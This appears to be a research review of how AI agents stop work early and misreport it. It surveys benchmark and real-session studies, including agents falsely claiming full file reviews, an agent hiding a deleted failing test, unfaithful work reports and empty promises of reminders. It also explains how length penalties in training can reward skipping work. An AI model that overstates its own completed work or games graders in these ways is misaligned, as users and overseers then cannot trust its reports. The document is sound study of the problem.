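A program counted a file as touched if the agent's tool results contained at least one line that appears in no other file. This standard is lenient because a single line from a search is enough, and files read by subagents also count. When a run left files untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's reply and saved report with the list of those files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it or claimed a full review. The researchers repeated this judgment eight times for each run, and all eight verdicts agreed in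 91% of cases. Most disagreements were between not mentioning the gap and falsely claiming a full review. The verdicts are therefore consistent, but this doesn't show that they are correct.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They admitted this in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213 and falsely claimed a full review in 409. Smyth and colleagues count the last two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, as misleading.

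| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Kept silent | Claimed a full review | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
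| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Failing to mention unread material and falsely claiming to have read it should be counted separately, because models differ so much in which they do. Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims, in about 10% of its incomplete reviews, but in 66% it did not mention the gap. In every incomplete review, Claude Opus 5 either disclosed the gap or wrote that it had read everything.

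Some agents greatly overstated how much they had read. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and wrote that it had read them all in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files and wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample". It missed a planted defect in one of the 46 files it hadn't opened. In a different run, Claude Opus 5 clearly disclosed what it hadn't read. It wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

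The agents probably did not leave files unread because their context windows were too small. The security audit's 100 files total about 17,400 tokens, less than 4% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. In one run, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the files but reported that it had read the full source.

The 67.9% figure isn't strictly a rate of premature completion, because some tasks may not require opening every file. Someone vetting proofs before sign-off has to look at each one, but a good planner might find the most urgent items in a backlog without opening 519 documents. Smyth and colleagues accept that an agent may reasonably search selectively. The evidence about reporting is stronger, because an agent that chose to sample the files could have said so in its report, as the prompt asked.

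Agents can also meet the lenient standard while reading shallowly. They read every distinctive line in only 19.3% of all runs. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the distinctive lines.

All these rates come from conditions that tend to produce the behaviour. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and chose large collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably lead to overclaiming. They also repeated eight runs in which open-weight models had delivered no review. In some of those runs, the agent ended by saying that work was still under way, which is also premature completion. All eight repeats produced a review, but they changed the pooled figures by at most half a percentage point.

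### Missed defects and the effect of subagents

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four serious defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

The false claim of full coverage didn't cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of defects, more than those that falsely claimed full coverage, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. Admitting a gap is still useful, because a user who is told that the review was complete has less reason to check the rest.

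The researchers also tested whether dividing up a long review would help. In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, they required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195.

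Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8% when the agent used subagents. Misleading reviews were less common overall, though, as the percentages work out to 276 without subagents and 183 with them, out of 600 each. The remaining incomplete reviews may also have been of a different kind, such as ones where a subagent skipped a few files and the main agent never found out. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

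### Reports from real sessions

Three studies have examined agents' reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. The studies therefore draw on much the same users and projects. One version of the collection contains 5,851 sessions from 205 code repositories, and about 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) of the research lab Transluce searched about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and the lab's own work for what she calls overselling. Overselling includes calling incomplete tasks done, overstating certainty and concealing ongoing errors. A language model applied a detailed rubric to find cases and judged whether each was severe. A severe case had to be blatant and persistent, contain evidence of malicious intent, or have significant consequences, such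 as unreviewed code going straight into a live product.

Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own 3,627 sessions. The procedure was the same for both, so the difference must come from the tasks, the models, the users or some combination of them.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used a much broader definition. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the session records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, though the absence of a test wasn't enough by itself. They sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each where possible, which gave them 435 reports of actual work. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the records up to that point, and another checked the result.

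By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Many of these claims may be unrelated to unfinished work. Yang and colleagues looked at the kinds of unfaithful claims agents make in a separate set of cases, in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem. They could classify 339 claims, a few of which fit more than one category.

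| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports that all changes are in place, but some of the page's forms still have the old text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent adds four items to a list of six and reports a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presents a possible cause of silent audio as the established one |
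| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports the new version as healthy on the basis of a check of the old one |

The most common form of overstated success was overstated completeness, which made up 32.4% of all the claims. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done", although the user's request was still open. The report was more convincing because the tests and the upload were real.

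Sorting out one of these problems took the user 4.3 further turns on average, with a median of three. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6. This excludes any time the user spent reading, testing or typing between the agent's output and the next message. The cases include only problems that users noticed. A false report that nobody challenges adds no time to the conversation but may take much longer to fix later.

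A model labelled 40.3% of users' messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. The rate was still 30.7% after the researchers excluded each user's first challenge, so users' annoyance often continued while the agent was fixing the problem.

### What a summary leaves out

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of the agent's work appears in its report. Across the 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, the final message referred to about one action in eleven. A model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Both figures were about the same whether or not a person later had to correct the agent.

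This is weak evidence of concealment. Sessions averaged about 65 tool calls and reports about four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one call, so even a perfectly honest short report would score badly. They also compared only the last message with the log of the whole session, so an action the agent had described earlier could still count as missing. Users rarely want to read about every file the agent opened, but they do want to know that the email reminders don't work, which might take one sentence.

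*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) uses a standard closer to what users need. It takes questions about the state of the task and compares answers based on the agent's report with answers based on the record of what the agent did. A report could leave out hundreds of actions and still do well if it covered what was finished, what failed and what remained.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but their automated judge failed a check against human coding. A person checked 99 claims and found 63 that the log didn't support, and the judge had accepted 37 of those 63. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often reports were false. The person's count can't be used to estimate that rate either, because the 99 claims came from those that simple matching rules couldn't settle.

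### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Silence or a false claim about unread files | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Silence or a false claim about unread files | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 work reports | 37.2% |
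| Zhang | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 3,627 Transluce sessions | 0.1% |

Most of the gap between 37.2% and 1.8% probably comes from how serious a false claim must be to count. An agent that miscounts a to-do list has made an unfaithful claim by Yang and colleagues' standard, but Zhang wouldn't call that severe. The type of work can't be the main reason, because both figures come from SWE-chat. Measuring whole sessions instead of single reports can't explain the gap either, since an agent has more chances to mislead in a whole session.

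The rates also have different denominators. The 80.4% figure is a share of reviews that were already incomplete, and neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhang restricted their counts in that way. As a share of all OverclaimBench runs, it falls to 54.6%. In Yang and colleagues' sample, 37.2% of the reports contained at least one unfaithful claim, but the published accuracy figures for an automated detector imply that only about 20% of individual claims were unfaithful. The share of reports is higher because a long report gives an agent more opportunities to get something wrong.

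The type of task probably explains much of the remaining gap between OverclaimBench and ordinary sessions. Reading hundreds of files is tedious, and a brief can look finished even if the agent hasn't read them all. In an ordinary coding session, the task may be small enough to complete, and the user may be there to run the program.

A study could also miss a large share of the false claims if it relies on asking a model a general question. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and transcripts and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It flagged about 60% of those the researchers had marked. A detector based on the researchers' categories flagged 87% and raised fewer false alarms.

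None of these figures measures how often an agent's claim of completion is wrong in everyday use. The best way to estimate that would be to check a random sample of completion reports against the original requests. The 37.2% figure comes closest to a general rate, but it includes errors unrelated to completion.

### Promised actions and unmentioned obstacles

An agent can also end its run by claiming that an action has happened when it hasn't, or by promising one that won't happen. For example, it might write "I'll tell you when the build finishes" in a harness that runs it again only when the user sends a message.

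*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other follow-up actions. When four small open-weight models had no tools and no information about whether they would run again, 45.9% of their responses failed, with failures including both empty promises and false claims such as "Reminder set". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a lower failure rate, 4.4%, mostly because it declined the request or asked a question instead. It also judged the answers, including its own, so its score may be too favourable.

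Telling the small models what they could and couldn't do between messages nearly halved their failures when the action was impossible. It made no difference when they had a scheduling tool; they still promised reminders without using it. An agent that has the tool but only promises a reminder leaves undone work it could have done, whereas an agent without the tool is at fault only for what it told the user.

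Agents can also conceal a problem that blocked the work and report success. Smyth and colleagues cite an experiment by Guo and colleagues, *Are your agents upward deceivers?* (2026), in which some agents did this when broken tools, missing files or decoy sources made their tasks impossible.

This result concerns what agents tell the user about unfinished work. It doesn't show that they give up too soon, since a missing file may be a good reason to stop. Instructions to report any obstacle might help but may not solve the whole problem. OverclaimBench's prompts already asked agents to describe the scope of their reviews, and agents still didn't mention the gap in 27.5% of incomplete reviews.

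### Does the agent know that its work is unfinished?

A false report doesn't by itself show that the model knew it was false. The transcript may contain the relevant facts without the model having used them when it wrote the report. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming in a way that doesn't depend on what the model knew, and they didn't question the agents at the end of the benchmark's runs. Their results still narrow the possible explanations.

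Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Simply losing count doesn't seem to explain this, because it should produce the most false claims among agents that missed only a few files. It's hard to see how an agent could open one of 240 proofs and honestly lose track of the rest.

The reasoning a model writes just before its report is clearer evidence of what it knew. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent was converting a set of tests to a new system. It deleted a test that kept failing, and noted in its reasoning that it had done so but that most of the core functionality was intact. It then gave the user a summary that had a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted" and didn't mention the deleted test.

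Other false reports look more like honest mistakes. Yang and colleagues describe an agent repairing a program with missing database tables. The agent added a routine to create the tables and reported that they would now exist. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent examined its routine only after that, and found that the routine discarded every command because each one started with a comment. The agent could have found the fault earlier, but nothing in the example suggests that it knew about the fault when it made its report.

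An agent can read the relevant material and still miss what it says. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a flawed proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the flawed step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the flawed one had none. The researchers suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

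An agent might do something similar when it summarises its own work, writing what a finished review usually sounds like, or what it had planned to do, without checking what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found some support for this. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work, although reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the agent's actions. They compared only broad types of action, such as reading and editing, so the result is weak evidence about individual claims.

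Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could produce false reports. A grader that can't distinguish a convincing summary from real work may reward both, as in Greenblatt's account of apparent-success-seeking. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported. The model would then never have been trained on the difference between doing the work and saying it was done, which would appear only on longer or more tedious tasks. Neither explanation requires the model to be aware that it is misleading anyone.

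OpenAI has attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. Those reviews were feasible, so the models may have learned to admit that a task is impossible but not that they hadn't finished a possible one.

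Questioning agents afterwards could help separate these possibilities, but Yang and colleagues selected only cases that ended in an admission, so their cases can't show how often agents would admit a gap. A better test would pause an OverclaimBench run just before the final report and ask a copy of the agent which files it had opened, without letting it look anything up. If the copy gave an accurate list and the original then claimed a full review, the model had the information and didn't use it. If the copy also named files it had never opened, the false claim would look more like a failure to keep track.

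## Experiments that change when an agent can stop

An agent that stops early may be unable to finish the task, even if it knows exactly what it has left undone. Researchers can test this by preventing the agent from stopping while keeping the model and task the same. If the score rises, the agent had been stopping before doing work it could do. Other experiments change only how much room the model seems to have left, or instead allow the agent to give up.

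### PaperBench with and without a finish action

In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025), agents try to replicate 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. Each agent gets a paper, a computer with one graphics processor and up to 12 hours. It has to write the code for the paper's experiments and a script that runs it all. The researchers then run the script on a fresh machine, and a language model grades the outcome against a rubric the agent hasn't seen. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total, and agents get partial credit.

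In the first harness, the agent could end its run with a tool. The researchers had already renamed this tool from "submit" to "end task" to discourage agents from using it too soon. They also instructed the agent: "Do not stop until you have replicated all results from the paper". Of the six models, all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still finished early in many runs. Agents most often said that the instructions had asked only for a partial replication. Others claimed to have replicated everything or said they had met a problem they couldn't solve.

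That excuse had some basis in the task description, which asked for "as many of the core contributions of this paper as possible", warned that there might not be time for everything, and told agents not to worry if they failed to reproduce particular parts. But it also told them to use all the available time and not to stop until they had reproduced the core contributions, so an agent that stopped early was disobeying a clear instruction. Removing the passage about partial credit would have tested whether it contributed to early stopping.

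These runs also provide some evidence about persistence instructions, which tell an agent to keep going until the job is done. The instruction clearly wasn't enough, though it may have helped. Starace and colleagues didn't run the same agents without it for comparison.

They then built a second harness with no finish action. The agent had to work until its time ran out, and if it sent a message without using a tool, the harness prompted it to continue. They also changed the prompts so that each call to the model requested only the next step towards replicating the paper.

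| Model | Overall score | Code written | Code run successfully | Results matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% to 8.5% | 5.1% to 16.4% | 0.6% to 0.6% | 0.4% to 0.3% |
| o1 | 13.2% to 24.4% | 19.5% to 43.3% | 5.7% to 4.5% | 0.0% to 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% to 16.1% | 35.4% to 27.5% | 1.8% to 1.1% | 0.7% to 0.9% |

The gain for o1 is unlikely to be due to chance, because its average score rose on all 20 papers. The score for o3-mini rose on 18 papers, but more than a third of its total gain came from a single paper. Claude's score fell on 14 papers.

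The new prompts probably explain most of Claude's five-point drop. Claude rarely finished early in the first harness, so removing the finish action should have made little difference to its score. If the prompts could lower Claude's score that much, they could also have produced some of o1's 11-point gain. A third harness, with the old prompts and no finish action, would have separated the effects of the two changes. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude would have beaten o1 in such a harness, but they didn't test it.

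### What the extra hours produced

Nearly all of the improvement came from writing more code. The share of code requirements that o1 met more than doubled, while the share it met for running the code fell slightly. o1 matched none of the papers' results in either harness. The second harness may have contributed to this failure because its standing instructions didn't remind o1 to check that the script reproduced the results, although the task description still explained how important the script was.

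Extending o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. In hourly snapshots from four of the papers, o1 made most of its progress in the first hour. It may therefore have lost less than an hour's useful work by finishing early. More progress was possible, since people with PhD-level training in machine learning started more slowly on the same papers but overtook o1 after 24 hours.

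PaperBench is good evidence that o1 and o3-mini could have done more than they did when they were free to choose when to stop. It doesn't show why they stopped. They might have misread the instructions, learned in training to give short responses, or judged that the rest was too hard. In all three cases, making the agent continue would raise its score.

It's also unclear whether the extra work would help ordinary users. The rubric gives points for correct code even if the script never runs it successfully, and it doesn't deduct points for clutter. A user might prefer a small program that works to a large one that doesn't. The user would also have to pay for the extra time. A 12-hour run with o1 cost about $400 per paper.

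Grading the same run twice would be a more direct test. The harness could save a copy of the work when the agent first tries to finish, make it continue, and save another copy later. The difference in grades would show how much worse the work would have been if the agent had stopped at its first attempt, with the prompts and earlier work held constant. Raising a limit on time or actions wouldn't make the agent continue, since agents often stop long before they reach it, as Vasudevan and colleagues found with their limit of 150 actions.

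Newer models may well behave differently, since every model in these PaperBench runs is now old and agents routinely work for much longer than they did in early 2025.

### Forcing a model to keep thinking

A reasoning model controls when it stops thinking as well as when it stops working. It writes out its reasoning, produces a special marker to end it, and then gives its answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) overrode the model's stopping point with a method they called budget forcing. When the model produced the marker, their software replaced it with the word "Wait", and the model continued reasoning.

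In one example, the model has to count the letter r in "raspberry". It goes through the word, counts two and tries to stop. After "Wait" is added to its output, it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

The researchers made the model, s1-32B, by fine-tuning an existing model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Budget forcing raised its score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is only two more correct answers out of 30. The score rose from 56.6% to 59.6% on 198 difficult science questions, and from 92.6% to 93.0% on an easier set of 500 mathematics problems. The AIME score levelled off after the researchers had blocked the ending six times. Blocking it too often could make the model get stuck repeating itself.

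Forcing longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used the same method on three small models made from DeepSeek-R1. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. They found a similar rise and fall on all three of their mathematics benchmarks.

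They argue that this happens because longer thinking makes a model's answers more varied. If the model's usual answer is wrong, some variety gives it a chance of hitting the right one, but too much spreads its answers too widely to hit it often. They illustrate this with two bell curves, one for the answers the model gives and one for the reward each answer earns. If the centres of the curves are a distance *d* apart, the average reward is highest when the two variances add up to *d*², and any further variety in the answers lowers it. On this account, a higher score after "Wait" may come from making another guess rather than from better reasoning.

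The choice of word doesn't seem to be the main limit. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a special token trained to replace "Wait". The paper reports larger gains where "Wait" already helped, and no significant benefit where it didn't.

Many models now think for longer than they need to. *VERS* (2026) describes an experiment on 387 questions in which a model thought until it had given the same answer at four checks in a row, which typically took about 540 tokens. When the model then continued as usual, it used another 2,388 tokens on average and got 53.2% right. A method that steers the model's internal activity cut the additional thinking to 588 tokens, with 53.0% accuracy. At least three-quarters of the additional thinking was therefore unnecessary for accuracy, to within about three percentage points.

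These experiments tested single answers, not long jobs with tools. An agent that has written seven of ten requested features still has work to do, whereas a model that has proposed an answer to a maths problem may be finished. The rise and fall in accuracy is still a reason to be careful with agents, because an agent forced to continue after it has finished may break something that worked. A stop hook is less likely to cause this if it sends the agent back only when a check finds something missing.

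### Hurry near the context limit

An agent may also stop because it estimates that its context window is nearly full. In 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised its work and made quicker decisions as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished although it had plenty of space left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise, but consistently too low.

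Cognition called this "context anxiety". It switched on a version of the model with a window of a million tokens, but capped use at 200,000, the model's usual limit. The model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts. The experiment is neat because it changed how much context the agent appeared to have, while the amount it could use stayed about the same. The evidence would be stronger with counts of finished and unfinished tasks, which Nolan's account doesn't give. Switching on the larger window might also have changed something else about how the model ran.

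Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own work on long coding tasks, and reports that compaction wasn't enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early. Clearing the context window completely and starting a new agent with a written handover did work. Compaction also frees up room, so the number of tokens left may not be the whole explanation. After compaction, the agent can still tell from the summary that it has been working for a long time, and the summary might carry over the tone of an agent that was about to finish.

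Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, did not wrap up early in the same harness, and that the resets had become "dead weight". Greenblatt, however, found that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window was full, with parts of the task missing. The difference may come from the tasks, since Anthropic's harness gave the agent one feature at a time, whereas Greenblatt often gave it large, loosely specified projects that were hard to check.

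*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) was an attempt to measure the behaviour with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and twelve need 4,095. All the problems fitted within the models' token limits. A panel of language models looked for attempts in which the tested model said that the task was too much for it, and the researchers worked out how many failures were of this kind.

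| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up, citing limits |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that had worried Cognition, is near the bottom. The two findings are compatible because Cognition saw the behaviour late in long runs, while the puzzle takes a single response.

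Attempts that mentioned such limits were 15.3 percentage points less accurate than others, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. Models also overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24% in these attempts, and underestimated them by 19% in the rest. Igbinedion and colleagues take this as a sign that overestimating leads the model to give up. But they asked for the estimate only after each attempt, and being stuck might cause a model both to mention the limits and to fail.

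They also tried to train the behaviour away by fine-tuning another model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such complaints. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles had odd numbers. With seven disks, the rate of complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one more problem solved out of 30. With five disks, the model solved two more problems. The model gave up much less often but usually still failed, which suggests that the seven-disk puzzle was too hard for it, even if its complaints gave the wrong reason.

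### Newer models with less room

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, November 2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, found that one recent model still tends to wrap up when it is running out of context. The researchers gave four models questions about US government finances that required searching through many documents. They artificially limited the context and compared two ways of handling the limit. In one, the harness summarised old material automatically. In the other, the model had a tool for doing this itself, and the harness warned it when the limit was close.

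With a limit of 64,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly responded to the warning by summarising and carrying on, while Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged it and gave its answer. Across all limits, Claude Opus 5.5 used the tool in 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the others.

This probably made it answer fewer questions correctly. When the context limit was low, Opus 5.5 scored lower with the tool than when the harness summarised automatically, and the gap closed as the limit rose. Besides hasty answers, lost evidence could explain the gap, because the harness deleted the oldest material when a request was too long, and a model that hadn't summarised could lose evidence it needed. There were only 90 questions, so small differences may also be due to chance.

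Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 5.5 was right that its space was limited, but it answered when it could have made more room, which may have been a mistake. The researchers had told the models to consider summarising only once they had used 85% of the space, and this instruction seems to have had a lot to do with it. Without the instruction, Opus 5.5 used the summarising tool regularly, and with a limit of 128,000 tokens it typically started when 16% of the space was used. Its accuracy didn't change noticeably at that limit or at higher ones, where it had more room anyway.

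### Letting agents give up

Stopping a hopeless run early saves time and money. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested early stopping with four open-weight models in text-based simulations, including household tasks such as examining a bowl under a desk lamp. Normally the agent continued until it succeeded or reached the step limit. The researchers tried adding an instruction that allowed the agent to exit, and separately a check after every step in which the same model answered yes or no to whether the run should end. They also combined the two, so that the check proposed an exit and the agent had to confirm it.

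Agents wasted many steps without these exits. In the household tasks, Llama 3.1 8B took 13.8 steps on average after it last made progress. Most of the exits cut this waste, often by more than half. Lu and colleagues call the loss in performance minor, but this is true of only some combinations of model and method.

| Model and environment | Type of exit | Average steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
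| Llama 3.1 70B, household tasks | Check and confirmation | 19.0 to 17.0 | 76.1% to 80.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, household tasks | Check after each step | 19.0 to 13.4 | 76.1% to 70.2% |
| Mistral 24B, household tasks | Agent's own decision | 25.9 to 17.4 | 58.2% to 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grid world | Check after each step | 27.1 to 6.6 | 41.1% to 16.1% |
| Mistral 24B, science experiments | Check after each step | 36.9 to 9.5 | 15.6% to 3.3% |

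In the grid world, the check reduced the number of completed tasks from 46 to 18 out of 112. Most of the runs that failed because of the check could have succeeded, since the same model had completed those tasks, or a similar number of others, when it had to continue. This is the PaperBench result in reverse, because scores fell when the agent was given a chance to stop.

Llama 3.1 8B needed about 66 steps per completed grid-world task before the change and 41 after it. That saving might be worthwhile for someone with thousands of interchangeable tasks, but a user with one task just wants it done. For Mistral 24B, the exits in the table raised the number of steps per completed task. The step counts exclude the checks, each of which takes another call to the model.

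Giving up does less harm if someone else takes over the task. Lu and colleagues had a stronger agent continue from where a weaker one had exited, and the pair did better than the weaker agent alone in the same total number of steps. Stopping early can be useful in this setup, as long as the agent reports that it is giving up and doesn't claim to have finished.

Agents can also go on for too long when stopping is allowed. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents searching for information rarely stopped when they judged that more searching would be useless. When they were made to stop, some copied the word "answer" from the instructions instead of giving an answer, because the instructions showed the format as "finish" followed by "answer" in brackets.

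## Length penalties in training

PaperBench showed that some agents stop while they can still do useful work, but it did not identify the cause. One possible cause is a length penalty in training. If longer attempts at a task receive less reward, reinforcement learning might teach a model to skip parts of the task as well as to write less.

### When stopping early pays

Suppose a model in training is writing a lending program for a town library and has met eight of the ten requirements. Meeting the other two would take another 40,000 tokens. At a penalty of 0.005 per thousand tokens, that lowers the reward by 0.2. Complete work earns 1 before the penalty. If the model stops now, the grader detects the missing work with probability *q* and gives 0, and otherwise gives 1.

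If the grader notices the gap with probability *q*, stopping earns an average reward of 1 − *q* and finishing earns 0.8, so finishing is better only if *q* is above 0.2. Stopping earns 0.5 on average if the grader notices the gap half the time, and 0.9 if it notices one time in ten. The tokens spent on the first eight requirements don't affect the comparison, because the length penalty on them is the same either way.

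A long attempt may also hit a limit on tokens or time before the grader sees it. Suppose finishing carries a 10% risk of this, and an attempt that hits the limit earns nothing but still incurs the penalty. Finishing then earns 0.7 on average, and the threshold for *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Difficulty also raises the threshold. If the model has only a 50% chance of getting the last two requirements right, and the grader overlooks botched work as often as missing work, *q* has to be above 0.4 for trying them to earn a higher average reward than skipping them. Greenblatt's observation that Claude tended to skip the harder parts is consistent with this, but also with other explanations.

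The calculation assumes that every token carries the same penalty and that the grader gives zero reward if it detects a gap. The second assumption favours finishing. If the grader instead gave 0.8 for meeting eight of ten requirements, stopping there would bring at least as much reward as finishing, even if the grader detected every gap. Training reinforces whichever attempts receive more reward, without the model working any of this out in advance.

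Even a tiny length penalty can affect training as much as a larger one. In a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two attempts stop early, two finish, and the grader accepts all four. If the penalty lowers the reward for the finished attempts from 1 to 0.8, they end up with −1 each, and the attempts that stopped early get +1. A penalty a hundred times smaller would give the same result. Cursor left out the division when training Composer 2, the model behind its coding agent, because dividing gives small differences far too much weight when all the attempts are equally correct (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

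### Why developers charge for length

Reasoning models tend to write more and more as reinforcement learning goes on. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, call this overthinking and give the extra compute it uses as a reason for a length penalty. Longer reasoning can also slow training. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small coding agent at Microsoft in several rounds, and its reasoning grew so long that each further round took more compute.

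Each tool call adds to the computation an agent needs for the rest of a run, because the result stays in the context and the model processes it again on every later turn. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, examined 221 runs on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. They found that 68% of the tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. An agent could therefore make far fewer calls without omitting necessary work.

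Users notice delays as well. Cursor wants its model to answer easy requests quickly and take longer over hard ones.

### Two penalties from 2025

Du and colleagues compare the lengths of several answers to the same question. Each answer gets a score:

λ = 0.5 − (its length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

The shortest answer scores 0.5 and the longest −0.5. A correct answer always receives its score, but a wrong answer receives its score only if it is negative. The developers multiply this score by a weight and add it to the ordinary reward. A wrong answer therefore gains nothing from being the shortest, but an incomplete answer gets the full bonus if it is the shortest and the grader accepts it as correct. The penalty slowed early training.

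*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, charges only for answers that come close to the maximum length. Its "soft overlong punishment" is:

- 0 for answers of up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − length) ÷ 4,096 for answers between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens
- −1 beyond that

With the penalty, a correct answer that would normally earn 1 earns 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 0 at 20,480. This gradual penalty replaces a sudden one for answers that the length limit cuts off. The sudden penalty could punish sound reasoning only because it was long. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of gradual penalty to whole agent runs.

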